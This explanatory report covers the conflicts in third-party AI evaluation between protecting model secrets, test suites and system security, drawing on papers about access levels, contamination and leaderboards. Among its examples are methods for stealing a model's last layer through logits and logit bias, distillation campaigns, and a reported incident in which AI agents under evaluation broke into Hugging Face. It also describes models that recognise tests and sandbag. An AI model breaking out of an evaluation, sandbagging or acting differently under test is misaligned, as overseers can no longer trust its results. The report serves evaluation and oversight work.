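# Protecting the Model, the Tests and the Provider's Security in Third-Party AI Evaluation

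## The three things to protect and why they conflict

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the company that built an AI model tests what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives typical examples: checking whether a model could help someone develop a chemical weapon or automate a cyberattack, checking whether it deceives its users, and trying to get around its refusals.

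The provider is the company that built the model and controls access to it; some papers use "developer" or "model owner" instead. The evaluator is the outside organisation that tests the model. Evaluators include the nonprofit METR, which measures how much substantial work a model can carry out, Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend, and state bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a minimum standard of independence: an evaluator must not be owned or governed by an AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

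*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues against having providers publish everything, because many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes an approach that resembles financial auditing, where an outsider sees the private records and publishes only conclusions. The evaluator then has to protect confidential information, and three assets are at risk.

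The first thing to protect is the provider's model IP, meaning its valuable secrets: the weights, the architecture, the training methods and the code that runs the model. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them and knows the architecture can run it. Designs are also worth stealing, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given performance. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that they halve it about every eight months.

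The evaluator's test suite also needs protection, including its prompts, answer keys, scoring code and methods. If test material enters a model's training (contamination), the score no longer measures general ability or behaviour. Some prompts, such as those on cyberattacks, are also dangerous in themselves. Knowledge of the method alone can spoil a test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected the official test from the steering angle, speed and other readings, and adjusted their emissions accordingly. An AI provider would not need such a detector, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

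The last asset is the security of the systems the test runs on, whoever owns them. A test can give someone a way to steal the model, misuse it, or break into something else.

### One test run, three set-ups

Suppose an evaluator has 500 unpublished prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, an answer key, and a program that scores the replies. The evaluator wants to know how often a provider's unreleased model gives useful help.

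The evaluator usually sends the prompts to the provider's API, the interface through which outsiders reach a model running on the provider's computers. Encryption protects each prompt in transit, but the provider's server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The provider can therefore read and store all 500 prompts and their replies, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*. The evaluator keeps the answer key and scoring program, and the provider keeps the weights, although outputs can reveal some facts about a model. The provider may promise zero data retention, meaning that it will not store the session's prompts and outputs, but Bucknall and colleagues see no clear way for an evaluator to verify this. The evaluator also cannot easily tell whether the model behind the API is the one that customers will get.

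Alternatively, the provider can send the evaluator the weights and the code to run them. The prompts then never leave the evaluator's machines, and the provider learns only what the evaluator chooses to report. But the evaluator now holds a complete copy of the product. A thief who gets into the evaluator's network can take it, and the provider cannot see what anyone does with it. This set-up is trivial for models whose weights are already public, but providers rarely agree to it for proprietary ones. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received unencrypted frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret, though they write that some evaluators, mostly people with close ties to the provider, do get direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests.

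In the third set-up, both parties send their secrets to a separate protected machine. Trask and colleagues use a secure enclave, a hardware-protected environment whose memory the computer's operator should not be able to read. Each party first checks which software the enclave has loaded. The parties then send the weights and the 500 prompts over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results to one or both parties, and shuts down. This is called double-blind evaluation because the evaluator cannot see the model and the provider cannot see the tests.

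| Set-up | The provider can see | The evaluator can see | Security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts go to the provider's API | Prompts and outputs, but not the answer key or scoring code | Outputs, plus any internals the provider chooses to return | The provider's systems, where it can watch for misuse |
| Weights go to the evaluator | Whatever the evaluator reports | Weights, architecture, running code and outputs | The evaluator's systems, where the provider cannot watch |
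| Both go to a protected machine | Agreed results and the unhidden part of the evaluator's code | Agreed results and the unhidden part of the provider's code | The chip maker, the machine's operator and the loaded software |

The last row describes the design, but in the pilot that Trask and colleagues ran on a Google model, the evaluator went ahead knowing that it could not inspect all of the provider's code. It also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the report of what the machine had loaded.

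### Why each side wants what the other hides

Most of the conflict arises because evaluators need more than the model's outputs to do their work, and providers cannot let them work unsupervised.

Evaluators distinguish three levels of access to a model. Black-box access shows them only its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the logits, which are the scores the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before choosing one. White-box access gives them all the internals, including the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access reduces false negatives, cases where a model has a dangerous capability and the test misses it. With more time and information, evaluators also raise fewer false alarms.

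Logits are the simplest example of the gain. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question with probability 0.7. An evaluator who sees only outputs has to estimate that probability by asking repeatedly, and after 100 tries the standard error is still √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), about 0.046. With the logits, the evaluator can calculate the probability from a single query, provided the answer is one token long.

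To find the upper limit of what a model can do, evaluators also want a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a task looks much like one that can't do it. They want to know what was in the training data, since an impressive answer may be a near copy of something in it. Bucknall and colleagues mention GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive once one knows that people have posted collections of TikZ animals online.

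Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only the finished model shortly before release, because some of the worst risks may arise while the provider is still using the model internally, and many depend as much on the provider's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo's example is a July 2026 incident in which, according to METR, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

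Two large providers have moved in this direction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded evaluators. OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment. Apollo has an obvious interest in the conclusion it argues for, but it is right that even full access to a finished model doesn't show how the company used earlier versions.

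Providers want to see what evaluators do. An evaluator usually works under an exemption from the normal terms of use, because its prompts would otherwise get its account banned. The provider wants assurance that the evaluator stays within that exemption and protects what it receives. Charnock and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a malicious evaluator uses a version of the model that does not refuse requests to help with a real cyberattack. They also mention that an evaluator who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, therefore recommended in August 2025 that evaluators receive only the minimum information necessary, and only after showing that they can handle it securely.

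A provider may also want to watch an evaluation so that it can help. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour had they known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues concede this but reply that a provider can give much of that help by telling the evaluator more about the model. The evaluator may then have to rediscover some things the provider already knew, but they think independence may well justify that. Their reply seems right for test items, because a provider can explain how to get the best performance out of its model without seeing the prompts.

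### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues describe this conflict using sets. They call the model owner (here, the provider) M and the evaluator E. Each party i knows a set of information I_i and wants to keep part of it, P_i, from the other party, so P_M ∩ I_E and P_E ∩ I_M should both be empty. Each party also requires a set of information R_i from the other, so R_E is part of I_M and R_M is part of I_E.

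A privacy problem exists if P_M ∩ R_E is nonempty, meaning that the evaluator requires something the provider wants to keep private, or if P_E ∩ R_M is nonempty, the same thing with the roles exchanged. When both are nonempty, the problem is mutual. (The paper's verbal explanation of P_M ∩ R_E swaps the two parties; the definitions of the sets settle the matter.)

For the run with 500 prompts, the sets might look like this:

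- P_M = {weights, architecture, details of the safeguards}
- R_E = {architecture, exact model version}
- P_E = {answer key, scoring code, prompt log}
- R_M = {prompt log, evidence of the evaluator's security practices}

Here each side wants something the other keeps private. The evaluator wants the provider's architecture (P_M ∩ R_E = {architecture}), and the provider wants the evaluator's prompt log (P_E ∩ R_M = {prompt log}). If the provider hands over all of R_E, the evaluator's knowledge grows to I_E ∪ R_E, which includes the private architecture. If the provider refuses, the evaluator has to work without the architecture. The evaluator faces the same choice about sharing the prompt log.

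One way to resolve a conflict is to change what a party requires. The definition counts assurances as information, and an assurance often reveals less than the thing it concerns. For example, the provider can label each model version with an arbitrary identifier, which lets the evaluator compare results without learning anything about the design. The prompt log is harder to replace. The provider only needs to know that none of the prompts served a real attack. If it could get that assurance without the log, R_M would no longer include the log and the second intersection would be empty. But a person or program would still have to examine the prompts before giving the assurance.

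The definition also covers only what the parties demand from each other, so it misses information that a party receives without demanding it. In the API set-up, the provider receives all 500 prompts whether or not it wants them, because the model runs on its computers. The evaluator's secrets would therefore end up in I_M even if R_M were empty.

Bargaining power partly determines whose secrets are protected. Bucknall and colleagues observed in 2025 that external evaluation rested on voluntary agreements, so a provider that disliked an evaluator's terms could walk away. As a result, agreements usually protected the provider's secrets tightly and gave little protection to the evaluator's. Bucknall and colleagues also warned that a badly drafted legal duty could shift the advantage to evaluators and weaken the security of models. Providers have since made pledges. Anthropic reports that it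 signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but such a promise does not settle who gets to see the tests.

### Why security is a separate asset

Bucknall and colleagues consider two parties and the secrets each holds. This report adds security as a third asset. It does not simply fit their definition, because security is a condition of systems rather than an item that one side knows and can disclose or withhold, such as an architecture or a prompt log. Facts about security do fit, and R_M above includes evidence of the evaluator's security practices. But a provider can hold excellent evidence about a network's security and someone can still break into that network the next day.

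The threats that Hurel and colleagues collected from workshops and consultations with 39 experts support this. Of their seven categories of security risk, model theft and capability reconstruction involve secrets getting out. Others, such as model manipulation, credential compromise and access persistence, can do damage without either party learning anything the other wished to hide. The attacker may also be neither M nor E, such as a criminal who steals the evaluator's password. In the Hugging Face incident, the intruders were AI agents under evaluation, which the scheme also leaves out.

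Even a good solution to the privacy problem can weaken security. Suppose the 500 prompts run inside an enclave that works perfectly and returns the model's replies only to the evaluator. A dishonest employee of the evaluator adds prompt 501, a request for help with an attack on a real hospital. The provider's monitoring might have caught this request if it had come through the API, but the provider can't see prompts or replies inside the enclave.

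## What an evaluator's access can reveal about a model

How much model IP an evaluation exposes depends on what the provider lets the evaluator see. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much background information they get and how much time they have. They had in mind the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which providers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the Code doesn't define.

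### The three access levels

At AL1 the evaluator has black-box access to the model before release, to snapshots from earlier in its training, and to a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse. The evaluator can also read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and switch off the classifiers (separate programs that screen prompts and replies). An evaluator with the 500 cyberattack prompts could run them on both the helpful-only and the protected version to find out how much the safeguards block. Charnock and colleagues think this level suits minor updates and low-risk models, because it will mostly reveal obvious problems.

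At AL1, the evaluator learns the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message), which topics the provider left out of the training data, and how the filters and refusal logic work. The model's weights and architecture stay hidden. The paper calls what the evaluator learns "minimal information", but the filter details would help anyone trying to get past the filters. AL1 includes these details because the Code calls for evaluators to judge whether safeguards work.

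AL2 adds grey-box access. The evaluator can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset) without the provider filtering the data. It can also change how the model picks its next token, see the classifiers' scores, and read log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Fine-tuning on a few hundred solved hacking exercises, for example, could show whether a model that fails the 500 prompts is close to succeeding. This access creates risks for the provider, because the evaluator can work out some facts about the model's architecture from log-probabilities and ends up with a record of tricks that defeat the safeguards.

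AL3 is white-box access, which lets the evaluator see and change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The evaluator also gets gradients, which show how a small change in any of the model's numbers would affect the result. With this access, the evaluator can test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can, and run attacks that alter the model's internal state instead of its prompt. The provider also hands over a detailed breakdown of its training data, its methods for selecting that data, and full internal test reports, all of which a competitor would want. Charnock and colleagues, who relied on public information, knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a proprietary model, although Trask and colleagues mention a few with direct access to weights.

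The argument for giving evaluators higher levels of access is that lower levels can miss dangers. Sampling shows only how a model responded to the prompts evaluators tried, which are a tiny fraction of those possible. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods do not reliably find backdoors, which make a model behave badly only after a secret trigger, and that attacks on a model's internals uncover harmful behaviour that prompting missed. What evaluators can find also depends on how much time they have. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

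More access does not help every test equally. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. Access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Extra queries and computing power mattered more for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. In a third task, detecting lies told by four large language models, access to a first hidden layer brought most of the benefit, and seeing more layers sometimes did not help with kinds of lies that were missing from the auditors' training. None of these tasks measures a dangerous capability, and two of them used small classifiers, so the results do not refute the argument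 of Charnock and colleagues. But they do give a provider reason to ask which internals a particular test needs before opening all of them.

### What logits give away

The architectural leak at AL2 comes from the structure of a language model's last layer. The model first condenses the prompt into h numbers, called the hidden vector. The last layer, a matrix W, then turns these into l logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. In Meta's LLaMA models, h is between 4,096 and 8,192 and l is 32,000.

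Carlini, Paleka and colleagues turned this into an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Suppose someone sends n prompts and writes the resulting logits as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than either factor, and W has only h columns, so Q has rank at most h, however many prompts one sends.

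A toy model with five tokens and h = 2 makes this visible. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 2), and let three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 1). A customer sees neither W nor the hidden vectors, only these logits:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 5 |
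| E | 3 | −1 | 5 |

In every row, the third number is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, so the customer can conclude that h = 2.

The first two columns also nearly reveal W itself. They equal W·G, where G is a 2 × 2 matrix that the customer doesn't know. The customer can't find G from logits, because a model with last layer W·G and correspondingly adjusted hidden vectors would give the same logits.

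Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of Q, which measure how much of the data lies along each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. With Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose h is 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with the number of prompts but stopped at 2,048.

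Commercial APIs did not return full logits even then. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and let customers add a number, the logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could use these two features to recover the logits. To measure an unlikely token i, the attacker adds a large bias B, which moves i into the top five alongside R, the token that is normally most likely. The log-probabilities y_R and y_i contain the same normalising term, so subtracting them cancels it and gives the difference between the original logits, z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B. (The paper prints B with a minus sign, which is inconsistent with its definitions.) Repeating this across the vocabulary, four tokens at a time, gives every logit relative to R.

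With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

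OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The hidden dimension gives a clue to a model's total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer and no obvious way to extract the layers below it. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) uses a small artificial model to explain part of the difficulty. In one matrix below the last layer, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters could change without altering any output, so no number of outputs could reveal them.

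OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack. Accounts differ on what providers now offer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose scores for the top 20 tokens. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that most commercial providers return only the log-probability of the chosen token and no longer allow logit bias.

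Even the stricter kind of API reveals something about a model's size. Ellis and colleagues sent models mixtures of scripts and symbols, which make the next token hard to predict, and sampled each prompt until the same large set of tokens had appeared after every prompt. This gave them a table of log-probabilities without using logit bias. They estimated the number of layers and parameters from how long the models took to respond. Across 32 open models, their estimates of h were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least three billion parameters, their estimates of the number of layers and parameters were off by about 53%. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters, which would cost over $200,000 at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens.

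An API that hides all the probabilities but keeps logit bias can still leak the logits. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the effect of adding a bias depends slightly on the size of the original logit. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used this to recover a pair of logits exactly from at most 52 queries, each returning one token, provided they knew the logits' approximate range. They also extracted the complete last layer of a small model, again up to an unknown G. In their tests, subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias stopped this leak.

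An evaluator at AL2 would not need most of this effort. If the provider returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, 500 replies of 100 tokens each would yield 50,000 columns, several times more than are needed to find an h of 8,192. The evaluator would not have to send a suspicious prompt. The provider could limit the damage by returning only the scores that a test requires. For a multiple-choice test, these are the scores of the four answer letters. They form a matrix with four rows, which has rank at most four and so cannot be used to find an h in the thousands.

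### Distillation

A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means collecting a strong "teacher" model's answers and training a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a typical case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The student learns selected skills rather than the teacher's full range.

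Distillation is legal and common, and companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

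In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory described distillation as the core of the six companies' strategy. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through grey-market resellers that hid where the requests came from, and had targeted chains of thought in particular.

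China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide, and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) notes that the foreign ministry addressed none of the claims about individual companies, and that none of the six companies was publicly known to have rebutted them by September 10. Chinese officials had sounded more flexible in private. AsiaOne reports that at talks in July they said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

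The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but its list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until the end of September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

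### What an evaluator adds to the exposure

Any customer of a released model can collect its answers for distillation, and a determined customer can estimate the model's size. Turning away evaluators doesn't prevent either, so an evaluation adds only the risk from what an evaluator can learn that a customer can't.

Evaluators add little to the volume of output available for copying a model. A run of 500 prompts yields 500 replies, a tenth as many as the Shanghai researchers selected and about 0.003% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. Large evaluations of AI agents produce far more text, but going through an evaluator would still be a slow and conspicuous way to copy a model that anyone can rent.

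Evaluators see things that customers cannot, and before release they may be the only outsiders with any access to the model. The helpful-only version answers questions that the public model refuses, so a student model trained on those answers would learn the skills that the safeguards are meant to withhold. Raw chains of thought also show how the model reached its answer, which makes each example more useful for training. Evaluators can already get all of this at AL1, so even black-box access carries risk.

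Efforts to prevent distillation can also interfere with evaluations. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. An evaluator that opens an ordinary account and sends 500 automated prompts fits that description fairly well. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's case averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so a provider can't use volume per account to distinguish evaluators from distillers. A provider that followed the advice could give an evaluator deliberately worse answers, and neither would know that the score was wrong. Registering the evaluator's account with the provider would prevent this, but the provider would then know which prompts are the test.

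### Large and small secrets

Model weights and architectural ideas leak in different ways because they differ so much in size. The weights of a model with 65 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 130 gigabytes, while an architectural idea may fit in a sentence.

The best-known leak of model weights from approved outsiders happened in 2023. That February, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but by then copies had spread, and a person with an ordinary 100-megabit connection could download the largest model in about three hours. Meta had already published the architecture and the code to run the models, so only the weights had been restricted.

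The comparison with evaluators is imperfect because Meta shared a research model widely under a licence, while an evaluator testing an unreleased product would work under much stricter rules. But in both cases, approval controls only who receives the first copy. Once a recipient leaks the model, the provider can't revoke anyone's access, add a safeguard or watch for misuse.

At AL1 and AL2 the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the most that outputs have revealed is the last layer. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator at AL3 might recover weights even without receiving a copy. The attacks they cite are weak evidence for this. According to Carlini and colleagues, one worked on a two-layer network and another on a model that was already mostly public. But simple algebra supports the warning. An evaluator who can see the vector x that enters a matrix and the vector y = Wx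 that comes out can calculate a matrix with d columns from d independent pairs. Each token of text supplies one pair, so for d = 4,096 a document of several pages could be enough. The obstacle that Khilar found below the last layer applies to someone who sees only outputs, not to an evaluator with this access. The evaluator would still have to take away at least as many numbers as the matrix contains, so a cap on egress, the information that leaves a protected environment, can give the weights substantial protection.

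A cap of that sort doesn't protect small secrets, because an evaluator can remember them. At AL2 an evaluator can work out the hidden dimension. At AL3 they can use the number and shape of the activations to work out how many layers the model has and how wide they are, and the accompanying documents describe how the provider chose its training data. Carlini and colleagues deleted all the data from their attack, but they still knew the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, and OpenAI could only ask them not to publish it.

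## How tests reach the provider and what follows

Once the provider's server has decrypted the 500 cyberattack prompts, the provider decides what happens to the text. The server may log every prompt and reply so that engineers can trace faults. A classifier may flag prompts as possible misuse because they ask for help with cyberattacks, and staff may then read them. The provider may also use logged text as training data.

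Test prompts can end up in a provider's training data without any bad intent. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers expose benchmarks when they test a model through an interface whose terms let the provider train on users' conversations. It cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have exposed test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, 4.7 million test items in all. The survey shows that OpenAI could have used this material but doesn't establish whether it did. A provider that wants to keep tests out of its training data may struggle to recognise them, because unpublished prompts look like any other customer's questions. The evaluator can't supply a list to filter by without disclosing the prompts, so the provider would have to exclude everything from the evaluator's account.

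Running a test through a provider's API gives the provider the questions but not the answer key. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this an input leak, as opposed to an input-output leak, which includes the answers. Withholding the answers offers limited protection, because a provider with the questions can have experts answer them.

Some evaluators therefore withhold their best test material from the provider. Bucknall and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, whose makers tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and did not send the fully private set through the API.

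### Four ways to distort a score

Prompts that a provider stores can accidentally end up in its training data without anyone noticing. The provider can also train on them deliberately. Hiding the prompts from the provider prevents both.

A provider can tune its model to a known metric without seeing the prompts. If it learns the score of each version, it can keep whichever changes raise the score, even if they help with little else. The name on the account or the typical layout of a test question may also be enough to reveal that a test is under way, even to someone who hasn't seen the prompts in advance.

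Leaked tests can distort scores in either direction. A provider wants a high score in mathematics but a low one on the 500 cyberattack prompts. If those prompts accidentally entered the training data with solutions, the model would look more dangerous than it is. A provider that wanted to look safe could instead train the model to refuse those 500 requests while still answering others like them.

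### What contamination does to scores

Early studies of contamination looked at public benchmarks. Xu and colleagues examined 31 open models using two collections of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. Each has a training part, which developers may train on, and a test part, which they should leave alone. The researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase the problems, then measured how often each model could predict the next five tokens exactly in the original and paraphrased text. In their worked example, a model gets 38.47% of these predictions right for the original training problems and 21.52% for the paraphrases, a relative drop of 44%. If the drop is much smaller for the test part, the model has probably trained on the training part. If the drops are similar, it may have seen both parts or neither.

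About half the models showed signs of having trained on the training part, which is allowed but makes comparisons unfair when developers don't disclose it. The evidence of training on the test parts was weaker. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, got every sampled continuation right for 223 GSM8K training problems, 67 MATH training problems and 25 MATH test problems. Trask and colleagues cite the study as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half the models, which goes further than the study's own wording. Anyone could download GSM8K and MATH, so the study can't show that an evaluator's private tests leaked.

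Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) created leaks of known size to measure how much a leak changes a score (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*). They trained language models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's 5,000 test problems and solutions. Models trained on up to ten copies scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to almost the maximum. For the same number of copies, scores rose more in larger models.

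The models had memorised solutions without learning mathematics they could use elsewhere. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to practically zero. Models usually choose each token with some randomness. Raising the randomness from none to a common setting also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution.

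Even a single copy had a measurable effect. The researchers recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text of the solutions, and fitted the formula

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the computing power used in training and R the number of copies. E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. Without any copies it was 3.594, and with 316 copies it was 0.0347. Almost all the models that had trained on even one copy already had a loss below 3.594. If the formula holds at any scale, reading the test once improves a model's predictions of it more than unlimited computing power would. It just isn't enough to make a small model write out correct answers.

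This experiment shows what contamination does, but it is not evidence that private tests leak, because the researchers planted a public test themselves. They also planted full solutions, which a provider does not receive from an API run. The clean models could solve almost none of the problems, so the results are weak evidence about models that are already good at mathematics. The number of copies needed may be very different for a frontier model. One logged copy of 500 prompts would be a tiny fraction of the text used to train such a model from scratch, but a much larger fraction of a small fine-tuning dataset.

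### Choosing the best score

A provider can also get a flattering score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site let some providers test versions privately, with no obligation to publish the results. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

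Every rating contains some chance error, so the highest of several ratings will on average be too high, even when all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies got 1,052 and 1,069 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two versions that did differ scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them. It is less clear how much a provider gains from testing many versions, because the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

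A provider could use the same trick on the cyberattack test by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose ten versions each have a 30% chance of giving useful help on any prompt. Over 500 prompts, the standard error of each score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the ten scores would be about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate, or about 27%. Keeping the prompts secret would not prevent this. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and limiting how many versions a provider can test at once, for example to three.

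Their study also shows how much test material reaches providers through APIs. Providers that ran their own models for the Arena could collect every prompt sent to those models, and Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. To measure how much this data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test with similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

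The study establishes selective reporting and shows that providers could have benefited from the prompts, but it does not show that Google or OpenAI trained on them. The prompts came from the site's users, not from an evaluator's confidential test. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

### Where the Volkswagen comparison fails

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a good analogy for a model recognising that it is being tested, but a poor one for contamination. An honest carmaker can know the test procedure in advance without spoiling the result, because the test still measures the car's actual emissions. A language model that has memorised the answers, however, can pass without having the ability being tested. The scandal is therefore a reason to disguise when a test is happening, but not in itself a reason to hide the questions.

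The comparison with Volkswagen also implies that someone at the company decided to cheat. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests, but a language model can learn from its training data what tests usually look like and behave differently when given one, without anyone having planned it. Investigators could measure a Volkswagen's emissions on an ordinary road, out of the company's reach. An evaluator can only partly imitate this by sending prompts from an ordinary customer account, because the prompts still run on the provider's computers and customers can't access an unreleased model.

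### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a well-documented case in which a provider held most of an outside organisation's test. The research group Epoch AI announced this collection of very hard, unpublished maths problems in November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch put the scores of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini below 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI presented o3 with a score of just over 25%, and a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support.

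In January 2025, a post on the LessWrong forum, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch had told them not even to email about the problems, to prevent leaks. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply and wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access. OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, Besiroglu wrote, but had agreed verbally not to train on them.

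Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to all the problems and solutions, except that it would get only the problems for a set of 50 still in preparation. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

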